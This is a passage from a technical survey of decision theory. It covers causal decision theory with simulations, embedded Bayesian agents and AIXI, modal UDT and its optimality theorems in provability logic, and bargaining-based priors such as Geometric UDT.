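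Cooper and colleagues extend this to other kinds of dependence. If simulations can reproduce the environment's response exactly, the result carries over. For example, Dorothea's model of her twin uses three simulations of her each time the twin makes the decision. The twin wakes twice to make it, so there are six simulations, and Dorothea assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. If simulations can only approximate the response, the policies CDT allows can approach the ex ante optimal ones as the models get closer. If the response is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can match its slope at the agent's current policy, either with simulations or with a rule for self-locating beliefs that doesn't involve simulations.

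In each case CDT permits the ex ante optimal policy, but it may permit worse ones too. When an agent coordinates with a copy, always choosing the worse act is also stable, because neither copy gains by changing alone.

The method fails for some discontinuous responses. Consider a predictor that fills the opaque box if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least one half. Her best policy is to one-box with probability exactly one half. CDT endorses this mixture only if the two acts have equal expected value. If she might be a simulation whose choice determines whether the box is filled, the values are equal only when her credence in being a simulation is 1/1,001. Doubling the smaller prize leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the required credence to 1/501, and a belief about where she is should not depend on the size of the prizes. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some discontinuous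 cases no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always makes CDT compatible with the ex ante optimum. They also show that their results hold only if the separate choices of the agent's copies and other dependants are statistically independent once their policies are fixed.

The agent may also have no reason to think she is in a simulation. MacAskill notes that a predictor could do better than chance by knowing, for example, that Scots tend to one-box and the English do not. Such a predictor has no model of the agent, so she could not be that model. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as she does, whether or not it is literally a simulation. This covers accurate predictions, but not a guess based on nationality, which would stay the same if she chose differently. MacAskill uses the example against functional decision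 theory, which he thinks would then recommend two-boxing, although many people's reasons for one-boxing have nothing to do with how the predictor works.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also treat her own behaviour as part of the world she is uncertain about. Everitt and colleagues study agents that alternate between acting and observing, and extend EDT to them in two ways. An *action-evidential* agent treats only her next act as evidence, while a *policy-evidential* agent treats her whole future policy as evidence. For CDT the two extensions coincide, because an act treated as a causal intervention is not evidence about anything causally upstream of it.

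In their example, a parasite makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent reflects that she would not pet the kitten, concludes that she is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent does not have this evidence yet, so she goes to the doctor.

Neither agent is updateless, because both still condition on what has happened so far. Both would refuse to look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, because they would two-box once they knew what was inside. So an agent can evaluate whole policies and still depart from UDT, which also requires evaluating them from before the observation.

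*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the action-evidential approach. Its *embedded Bayesian agent* has a prior over *universes*, each of which specifies how she will act and how everything else will respond. She updates this prior on her own actions and perceptions. Averaging over universes gives a distribution ρ with two parts. The self-model ρ(a | h) predicts her next action after a history h, and the environment model ρ(e | h, a) predicts what she will perceive if she takes action a.

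To find an *embedded best response*, the agent replaces the self-model with a policy π and keeps the environment model:

ρ^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) ρ(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

where hₖ is the history before step k. She then looks for a policy that maximises expected discounted reward under ρ^π after every history. For the environment model to be defined everywhere, ρ must give every history and action some positive probability. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

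In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent assigns a prior of 45% to a universe where both programs cooperate, 45% to one where both defect, and 10% to one where each tosses its own fair coin. The other program cooperates with probability 95% conditional on her cooperating and 5% conditional on her defecting. Cooperating is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and defecting is worth 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, so she cooperates. A causal agent with the same prior would not treat her own act as evidence about the other program's. She would put the other's chance of cooperating at 50% either way, value cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, and defect.

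However, the embedded best response does not optimise the policy in UDT's sense. The environment model ρ(e | h, a) conditions on the act but not on the policy π, so it gives the same probabilities whatever policy the agent is considering. Within this model, the classical equivalence therefore holds, and planning ahead agrees with updating at each step. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees whether the box is full before she acts. Her probability of seeing it full is the same for every π, so her best response to a full box is to take both boxes. The paper notes that an ordinary agent who was certain of the environment ρ(e | h, a) would behave identically, although the embedded agent's beliefs are richer. It sets aside functional and policy-evidential decision theory because they are hard to formalise in this setting and have little connection with current AI models that predict sequences.

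The guarantees for embedded Bayesian agents depend on a *grain of truth*, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent. If this condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the truth. Standard universal agents cannot meet it when the environment contains others like them. For example, AIXI's hypotheses cover a very wide class of computable environments, but AIXI is harder to compute than any of them, so none of its hypotheses can contain another AIXI.

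In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI, which they call joint AIXI, that uses one universal distribution for its actions and perceptions together. In their trivial test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives a reward equal to its choice. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's model always gives them at least some fixed positive probability. Joint AIXI counts actions as evidence, so a sufficiently complicated sequence of them can keep shifting weight towards hypotheses that are wrong about the rewards.

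The result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the model's probabilities to sum to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. Whether this works for random environments is an open question.

They favour a different repair that uses *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. With such an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include universes that contain the agent. A program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, but the theory still assumes unlimited computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles and a new alternative, the reflective universal inductor, to give its agents a grain of truth. This solves a prediction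 problem but leaves the choice rule unchanged, so an agent with a perfect model of its universe would still take both boxes on seeing the second one full.

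## Optimality theorems for updateless agents in provability logic

An agent with a perfect model of its universe still faces questions about what would happen if it took actions that its own program rules out. The theorem for whole policies assumed these questions were already answered. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls them "logical counterfactuals" and describes them, along with choosing whole policies, as a promising path for research. In one mathematical model, the agent looks for the answers by searching for proofs about itself, and the model is simple enough that we can prove how well such an agent does.

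### Programs that refer to each other

The model has two programs, a universe U and an agent A. In Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the U for Newcomb's problem runs A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, runs A again to see which boxes it takes, and returns the payoff. A has the source code of both programs, but it cannot just run U, because U would run A, which would run U again, and so on forever. As *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains, A has to reason about U abstractly instead, for instance with proofs.

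The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), which can express statements about what programs output by coding them as statements about numbers. The agent also needs to know when no proof exists, but in that case an ordinary search would run forever. Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, who worked out the basic idea together, therefore give the agent a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent can use it to check whether a proof exists, because a program that searches for a proof stops if and only if there is one.

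Logicians write □p for "PA proves p". *Gödel–Löb provability logic* adds this symbol to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". According to *A primer on provability logic*, the logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every statement obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

The logic is useful here because it can handle circular definitions. Suppose two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the program cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other copy cooperates. If c is the statement that the program cooperates, then c is equivalent to □c. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "□c implies c", then PA proves c, so the two copies cooperate, even though mutual defection also seems to fit the definition.

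If a statement is defined in terms of itself and every self-reference is inside a box, the definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and a computer can find it. Patrick LaVictoire and others used this fact in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) to study programs that can read each other's source code. They showed that two such programs can cooperate even if they are written differently.

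### The modal UDT algorithm

Slepnev later restated his agent in provability logic, a modal logic, and the result became known as modal UDT. In the version used by Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, the agent has a numbered list of actions and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst, and it proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in order, and take the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
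2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next best outcome, and continue down the list.
3. If PA proves nothing of this kind for any outcome, take the first action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives an example in which the universe pays 10 if the agent takes its first action and 5 otherwise. Let a be "the agent takes the first action" and u be "the universe pays 10". The universe's code makes u equivalent to a. The agent takes the first action exactly when PA proves that doing so earns 10, so a is equivalent to □(a → u), and therefore to □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so a is true and the agent gets 10.

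In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's list of outcomes begins with 1,001,000. Under U's code, one-boxing earns 1,000,000 and two-boxing earns 1,000. If PA also proved that two-boxing earned 1,001,000, the two statements about two-boxing would imply that the agent does not two-box. But the agent would find the proof and two-box, so PA would have proved something false. PA proves only true statements, so there is no such proof, and the same argument applies to one-boxing. The agent moves on to 1,000,000, finds the proof that one-boxing earns it, and one-boxes.

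The argument is needed because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. For any agent that one-boxes, "if I two-box, I get 1,001,000" is therefore true. Slepnev remarks that so is the claim that two-boxing would have made Santa appear. An agent that acted on a proof of such a statement could be badly misled. Slepnev's 2011 agent had a safeguard, which he called playing chicken with the universe. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes it immediately. Since PA proves only truths, it never proves in advance that the agent will avoid an action. Modal UDT as described above lacks this step, but Fallenstein checked that the main optimality result should also hold for a version that has it.

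The model contains no observations, so an "action" can also be a whole policy, such as paying Omega on tails. The model contains no probabilities either.

### Extensional problems and problems about proofs

A *modal decision problem* is a universe with an empty slot for an agent. A *modal decision theory* is an agent with an empty slot for a universe, and the agent may mention the universe only inside boxes. Combining the two gives a circular definition with exactly one solution, so every theory has a definite action and outcome in every problem.

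An extensional problem is *provably extensional* if the logic proves that agents that act alike in it always get the same outcome. Any universe that uses the agent only by running it is provably extensional. In Slepnev's Newcomb program, for example, a one-boxer gets 1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets 1,000, whatever reasoning led to the choice.

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. One agent always one-boxes, and another one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both one-box. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it proves only that the first agent one-boxes. The first agent gets 1,000,000 and the second gets nothing.

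A modal decision theory receives a universe that already contains the agent, rather than a problem with an empty slot for the agent. Fallenstein explains why in *On notation for modal UDT*. Given the slot, a theory could look up what each *constant agent* (one that always takes the same action) would get, then copy the most successful one. This would be optimal in every extensional problem, but it treats the agent as a separate, replaceable part, and the research is about agents that are ordinary parts of their universes.

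### A problem built against each theory

In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone described two problems aimed at Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). In the first, Omega has simulated a TDT agent and filled the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed. A TDT agent treats its own choice and the simulated one as the same, so it one-boxes and gets 1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the box is full and take both boxes for 1,001,000.

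In the second problem, the agent may take one of ten boxes. Omega puts 1,000,000 in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. An agent that follows the theory can do no better than choose at random, which wins 10% of the time. Anyone else can work out that the money is in box 1. (Hoang's result about n boxes has the same structure.) In both problems the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, so drnickbone considered them as fair as Newcomb's problem.

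Several commenters noticed that the same trick works against any decision theory, and Fallenstein proved this for modal decision theories. For every such theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is a provably extensional problem in which T gets the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best.

In this problem, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action T would take in the same problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action. This definition is circular, but it has exactly one solution because T refers to its universe only inside boxes. The outcome depends on the agent only through whether its action matches T's, so the problem is provably extensional. T's action always matches its own, so T gets the second-best outcome, while a constant agent that takes a different action gets the best.

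Suppose T is modal UDT and there are two actions. PA proves that the agent gets the second-best outcome, since its action is always the same as T's. A proof that the first action leads to the best outcome would therefore imply that the agent does not take the first action. But the agent would take the first action if there were such a proof, so none exists, and the same holds for the second action. The agent then looks for an action that provably leads to the second-best outcome, finds that the first one does, and takes it. An agent that always takes the second action does better.

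Fallenstein calls these "evil" problems. Nobody could build one against a procedure that compares constant agents. Whichever of the two actions the procedure chose, the constant agent taking the other would do better, so the procedure would have to choose that one instead, and the circular definition would have no solution. The negative result therefore depends on the agent having to learn the consequences of its actions by proof.

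### Optimality with the right axioms

Modal UDT does badly in its evil problem because PA does not prove that the second action would lead to the best outcome. That statement is true, however, so one can add it to PA as an axiom. In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version for agents that search only for proofs of limited length.

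An extensional problem assigns one outcome f(i) to each action i. Let φ be the statement that, for every i, a constant agent taking action i gets f(i). Let b be the best of these outcomes, and let k be the first action that leads to it.

PA plus φ proves "if I take k, I get b". An agent that takes k acts like the constant agent that takes k, so by provable extensionality both get the same outcome, which is b according to φ. The search therefore stops at this proof if it has not stopped already.

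The agent cannot stop earlier. Suppose it first found a proof of "if I take i, I get o", where o is better than b, or where o is b and i comes before k. It would take i. Since PA and φ are true, whatever they prove is true, so the agent would get o. But no action leads to anything better than b, and no action before k leads to b. So the agent takes k and gets b.

Here φ more or less gives the agent the payoff table. The theorem shows that an agent inside the universe can use the table safely, because it won't find a misleading proof about its own action first.

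A commenter suggested, and Fallenstein then proved in detail, a stronger version in which the agent does not need the whole table. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory R if UDT's axioms are true and prove which action R takes and which outcome R gets. Suppose R takes i and gets o. Any agent that takes i acts like R, and the problem is provably extensional, so the axioms prove "if I take i, I get o". The search stops at this proof or at an earlier one for an outcome at least as good. Since the axioms are true, the agent gets the outcome specified in the proof where the search stops.

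The axioms need not be specific to the problem either. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each payoff fact in a modal decision problem, some system in this series proves or refutes it. Modal UDT is therefore optimal in any provably extensional problem if it uses PA+n for a large enough n.

For the evil problem for ordinary modal UDT, n = 2 is enough. Neither PA nor PA+1 proves which action ordinary modal UDT takes in that problem, but PA+2 proves that it takes the first. A modal UDT agent that uses PA+2 can therefore prove that the second action leads to the best outcome, and takes it. This agent has its own evil problem, which requires a larger n.

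### Whether the rival only thinks longer

One reply is that the negative result is a computational trick. To beat UDT in an evil problem, a rival such as a CDT agent has to work out what UDT would do. This takes more thinking, and it is unsurprising that an agent does better when it thinks for longer. The UDT agent would do just as well if told what the rival had decided, so the rival has more information but not a better way of making decisions.

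The first part of this reply is too strong. An agent that always takes the second action wins modal UDT's evil problem without any reasoning, but only by luck, and it does badly wherever the first action is better. The reply is right about a rival that wins by reasoning, because PA does not contain the fact that the rival needs. The strengthened theorem also supports the second part, since modal UDT can match the rival given only a proof of what the rival does and gets.

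But adding axioms doesn't produce a theory that does best on every problem, because the construction applies to the extended theory too. Each problem has a large enough n, but no single n works for all of them.

Randomising is only a partial solution. An agent with a private coin would differ from a simulation of itself half the time, so it would get the best outcome in half of all cases. But in drnickbone's ten-box problem, Omega responds to the agent's probabilities rather than to a single result, and randomising wins only 10% of the time.

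### When the universe responds to proofs

The optimality theorem covers only provably extensional problems. By March 2015 LaVictoire had shown that it does not extend even to simple universes whose outcomes depend on what PA proves about the agent.

An example with two universes shows why. In the first, the agent gets utility 1 if it takes its first action and PA proves that it does, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the same rule applies to its second action.

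| Theory | Pays for provably taking the first action | Pays for provably taking the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 1 | 0 |
| Always take the second action | 0 | 1 |
| Modal UDT | 1 | 0 |

Each universe is easy to win on its own, but no modal decision theory wins both. If some theory did, PA would prove that it takes the first action in the first universe and the second action in the second.

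We now add to PA the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA cannot refute this axiom, because that would mean proving its own consistency, so the enlarged system is consistent. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, the enlarged system proves every statement of the form "PA proves p". A modal decision theory's action depends on its universe only through such statements, so the enlarged system proves that the theory takes the same action in both universes. But it also proves everything PA proves, including that the two actions differ. This contradicts the enlarged system's consistency, so no such theory exists.

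Modal UDT loses the second universe because PA cannot prove that the agent takes the second action. If PA proved everything, the agent's first check would succeed and the agent would take its first action, and PA cannot rule out this possibility.

Extra axioms for the agent do not help, since the argument applies to every modal decision theory, including modal UDT with any φ. The reply about thinking longer does not apply, because the constant agent wins the second universe only because it is easy to prove which action it takes, and it has no information that modal UDT could use.

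A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that stronger axioms for the predictor make a difference. Suppose each of the two universes pays if the agent takes its required action and PA+1, instead of PA, proves that the agent does. One decision theory can now win in both by taking the first action if PA proves that it will be paid, and the second action otherwise. PA proves this in the first universe, by an argument like Löb's, but not in the second. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would take the first action in the second universe and get nothing. PA+1 can rule this out, so it proves that the agent takes the second action there, and the universe pays. The comment also considers a larger set of actions, with one such universe for each, and suggests that the number of universes in which a single decision theory can win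 depends on the strength of the predictor's axioms.

Even a strong predictor does not guarantee good results. The post studies *escalating* modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on each time a search fails, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones found nothing. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor using a system later in the series than any the agent uses would always predict the agent correctly. The post gives a universe in which such a predictor fails, and another in which a constant agent does better than escalating modal UDT. It suggests giving the predictor PA together with all true statements up to some level of logical complexity, a set no program could list.

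### Theories as rules and problems as states

These results look like statements about admissibility if we treat decision theories as policies and decision problems as states, so that a theory's payoff vector lists its outcome in every problem. The evil problems show that no theory gets the best outcome in every problem. They do not show that any theory is dominated, because a theory that does better than another in one problem may do worse in a different one.

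Dominance excludes some theories here, although it excluded no policy over a rich enough class of environments. Over all provably extensional problems with two actions, the theory "always take the second action" is dominated by a theory that takes the first action if PA proves that this leads to the best outcome, and otherwise takes the second. When the dominating theory takes the first action, it gets the best outcome, because PA proves only truths. When it takes the second, it gets the same outcome as the constant agent, because the problem is extensional. It does strictly better in a problem that gives the best outcome only for the first action. So the constant agent that beat modal UDT in the latter's evil problem is inadmissible.

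The difference comes from what the agent knows. A reinforcement learner does not know which environment it is in, so a policy that does well in one may have to do badly in another. A modal agent has the source code of its universe, so it can treat each problem separately and is uncertain only about what follows from that code.

The optimality theorem is weaker than a dominance result. It shows that for each provably extensional problem there is an axiom with which modal UDT does best. Constant agents trivially have a similar property, since in each extensional problem some constant agent does best. Dominance would require a single theory to do at least as well as its rivals in every problem, and the evil problems limit how close any theory can come to that. The theorem also considers one problem at a time, so it is not a complete class theorem. Neither of Fallenstein's results settles whether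 modal UDT with a fixed set of axioms is admissible.

If a finite list of provably extensional problems is fixed in advance, each problem needs some n, and the largest of these works for the whole list. Modal UDT using PA+n with that n gets the best possible outcome in every problem on the list, so no other theory does better in any of them. This leaves no trade-offs between the problems and no need for a prior over them. Demski points out that an agent following UDT must supply its own prior, and similarly, a modal UDT agent must be supplied with axioms. But axioms are true or false, and adding true ones does not worsen the outcomes of an agent with a halting oracle on such a list.

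LaVictoire's obstacle brings the trade-off back. In the two universes that reward provable actions, a theory can get (1, 0) or (0, 1) but not (1, 1). Suppose someone is designing an agent that will face one of these universes. If she gives the first universe a probability above 50%, she should build an agent that provably takes the first action, and if she gives it less than 50%, one that provably takes the second. Both designs are admissible, so choosing between them requires a prior.

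## Dividing the prior's weight among rival hypotheses

The designer who had to choose between two agents for the provability universes needed a prior. The complete class theorem would not have given her one, because different admissible policies correspond to different priors. One response is to treat the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and derive their weights from a rule for fair bargaining. This extends the theorem from single agents to groups of people, then applies the group version to the hypotheses of a single agent.

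### People in place of states

As Demski points out in *Complete Class*, the entries in a payoff vector can belong to members of a group instead of states of the world. Admissibility then becomes Pareto optimality for the group. By the same hyperplane argument, Slepnev's point about two merging agents holds for any group that can randomise: every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

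w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

for some weights that are not negative. The result closely resembles a theorem by John Harsanyi, which Demski considers the best justification for utilitarianism.

Pareto-optimality permits very unequal treatment. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units of something, and each one's utility is the amount he or she receives. Every division that leaves nothing over is Pareto-optimal, including giving Ann everything, and every such division maximises the sum of their utilities with equal weights. The weights also depend on the scale used for each person's utility. Jessicata objected that utilitarians usually value equality, which the theorem does not imply. Demski answered that the theorem about states also establishes only that there is some prior, and that further considerations have to narrow down the weights in both cases.

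### Parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's formula covers people who share the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, extended it to two parties who build a machine to act for them and disagree about how its environment works. Each party knows the other's beliefs and has nothing more to learn from them. The machine can toss a coin at the start to choose between policies, so expected utilities mix linearly. Critch counts a policy as Pareto-optimal unless another is better for both parties. On this definition, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some weights that are not negative and sum to 1, it maximises

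w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where each party's expected utility uses that party's own beliefs.

As in Wald's setting, the machine can optimise for each observation separately. After observing o, it should choose the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a].

In effect, the machine multiplies each party's original weight by the probability that party gave to the observation. Suppose two parties start with equal weights and give some event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the event occurs, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If it doesn't, they become 0.05 and 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' theorem, but a party that predicts well gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its forecasts.

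In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing it equally. Critch proves that a robot whose weights stay fixed after the observation cannot carry out this policy, and that anything it could do instead would be worse for Alice or for Bob.

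The policy is a bet, and it appeals to both of them only because each is confident that the other is wrong. Whatever colour appears, they get 30 in total, whereas sharing would give them 40. Demski describes the parties in Critch's theorem as betting their votes, and grants that the result may be too harsh, since someone who has lost her whole stake has no reason to keep cooperating.

The shift in weights relies on the equivalence between planning ahead and updating, which holds only if P₁(o) and P₂(o) do not depend on the machine's policy. Critch warns that the framework is unsuitable for machines that others may copy or simulate. In such cases, the weighted sum of expected utilities before any observation still characterises the Pareto-optimal policies, provided the machine tosses its coin before anything reacts to it. But the machine can no longer find the right action after o just by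 rescaling the weights.

The proof treats the two parties as a single agent that is unsure which party is right, both about the facts and about what is worth pursuing. Critch uses this only as a mathematical device, but a single agent may really be uncertain about both. Such an agent's prior already gives weights to its hypotheses, so it needs some reason to bargain over those weights.

### Priors worth revising

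Demski gives a reason in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives 50% to living in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update on what they observe. The other 50% is split equally between meeting Omega on Earth after heads and after tails. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of 0.25 × 10,000 − 0.25 × 100 = 2,475, so the agent will refuse if the lizards' reward is above 4,950. It will keep refusing no matter how much evidence it gets that it lives on Earth. The usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that the prior contains nothing like Lizard World. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds. A commenter suggested that worlds rewarding a policy and worlds punishing it might cancel out. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the problem but doubted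 that everything would cancel.

Demski also imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another 100 because of the same coin toss. An agent following UDT pays forever. Demski describes an alternative condition, Eventual Learning, under which the agent follows UDT but uses a prior that lags behind its current beliefs and is eventually updated on every observation. If the lag were a year, the agent would pay Omega for a year and then stop. Demski does not insist on this condition, and its drawback is that before the toss the agent would have preferred to keep paying.

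An agent that expects to update in this way might therefore want to modify itself so that it never does. Demski replied in 2024 that no theorem showed that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched such results for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025). These results do not remove the worry about broad priors, since an agent can be stable and still have a bad prior.

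The term "open-minded" comes from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*, which is about agents that have overlooked a possibility altogether. When an open-minded agent thinks of the new possibility, it adopts the prior it now believes it should have had at the start, and switches to the best policy under that prior. This is not a Bayesian update, because the old prior did not cover the new possibility.

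Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if neither does. At first she plans never to swerve, because he will foresee this and swerve himself. Then she sees him drive straight on, and it occurs to her that he may be a crazy driver who never swerves. If she had given this a probability c from the start, never swerving would have been worth −10c, and swerving whenever he doesn't would have been worth −1. So she now swerves if she thinks c should have been above 10%. But an ordinary driver can foresee this too and drive straight on to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also avoid such exploitation, and they would accept the exploitation.

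Demski extends the idea to agents that are unsure which prior they should use. Suppose the designers of an AI have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to find out which is correct. They would want it to update on the answer, especially if acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous according to the correct one. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that this update is no safer than any other, since something in the environment might punish the agent for making it. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when it did.

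### Bargaining over values

The essay suggested that hypotheses might bargain with each other but gave no exact rule. *Geometric UDT* gives one and introduces it with the example of an AI that must learn what people value. People value either rainbows or puppies, each with probability 50%, and the AI will soon observe which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table shows the expected utility of each policy under the AI's prior.

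| Policy | If people care only about their own world | If they care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, an updateless AI does what an updating one would do. In the right-hand column, people who value puppies also value the puppies that the AI would have made if people had valued rainbows. UDT then makes rainbows whatever it observes, because they are slightly easier to produce. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a term from another researcher, Diffractor. Setting their probability to zero would solve the problem, but Demski thinks human values may be like this. For example, someone who cares about what happens in abstract mathematical structures cares about things that do not depend on which world is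 actual. A commenter on *Complete Class* thought such preferences were irrational and not worth modelling.

Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. It starts from π_b, the policy that an updating agent would follow, and chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over π_b:

∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]

This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in bargaining theory, with π_b as the *disagreement point*, the result if the parties fail to agree. The rule has to exclude policies that make any hypothesis worse off than under π_b because, as a commenter noticed, the product of two losses is positive.

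In the right-hand column, updating is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows is worth 200 in the first case but 0 in the second, which is 90 less than updating, so the rule excludes it. No other policy is worth more than updating under one hypothesis without being worth less under the other, so the AI updates and makes what people value.

With different numbers, a trade is possible. Suppose that in the world where people value rainbows, the AI can make either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 60. In the world where people value puppies, it can make either rainbows worth 200 or puppies worth 30. People again care equally about both worlds.

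| Policy | People value rainbows | People value puppies | Prior of 50% | Prior of 3/13 on rainbows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | 69 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 | 69 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 30 | 65 | 46 |
| Make what people don't value | 200 | 60 | 130 | 92 |

Under the original prior, UDT would always make rainbows. Under the bargain, the AI makes what people don't value, which gains 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 30 for the puppy hypothesis. The AI then makes rainbows exactly where people value puppies, which is an improvement only for people who care as much about the world they are not in as about their own.

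We can also calculate the prior that makes this policy optimal. A small change raises the product only if it raises the sum of the two utilities weighted by 1/100 and 1/30, the inverses of the gains. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights give a prior of 3/13 and 10/13, which Demski calls a "fair prior", as opposed to the agent's "honest prior" of 50%. Like the prior that fits a worst-case choice, the fair prior changes whenever the payoffs do.

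Pareto optimality rules out making what people value in this example, because the bargain is better under both hypotheses. It does not settle whether the bargain is better than always making rainbows. Maximizing the product of gains selects the bargain, and it does not require a common scale for the two utilities. If we multiplied every puppy utility by ten, the product would be ten times larger for each policy, so the bargain would stay the same. With weights fixed at 50%, the same change would make the AI switch from always making rainbows to always making puppies.

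A commenter thought that if, under both hypotheses, people care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is correct. Demski replied that this would be right if the 50% described people's actual preferences. If it describes their uncertainty about their true values, they should prefer a policy they know to be better by those values, whatever they are. But the bargain is guaranteed to be at least as good only when compared with updating. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 300 and the bargain only 200. The case for the bargain therefore depends on wanting to protect each hypothesis from being ignored, which is a judgement about fairness and does not follow from expected utility.

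### How finely to divide the prior

The bargain depends on how the agent divides its prior. If a single hypothesis covers everything, the product has one factor, and the agent maximises expected utility under its whole prior, as UDT does. If the division is finer, each part must do at least as well as under the updating policy, so the agent has less freedom to sacrifice one part for another.

In counterfactual mugging, the updating policy is to refuse to pay. If a fair coin is one hypothesis, paying improves on that policy, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying does worse than refusing under tails, so the agent refuses. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, no division prevents one-boxing on a full box, because one-boxing gains 999,000 with certainty. The division matters again if the predictor is unreliable and its mistakes form a separate hypothesis.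 Under that hypothesis, an agent that would one-box on a full box finds the box empty and gets at most 1,000, while an agent that always two-boxes gets 1,001,000. The agent must therefore two-box, however rare the mistakes are.

Demski suggests raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, which makes the division matter less. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the same formula for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They point out that splitting a theory into identical copies then has no effect, because xᵅ · xᵝ = xᵅ⁺ᵝ. But heads and tails favour different policies, so they are not copies of each other, and the exponents do not change the verdict on Omega's request.

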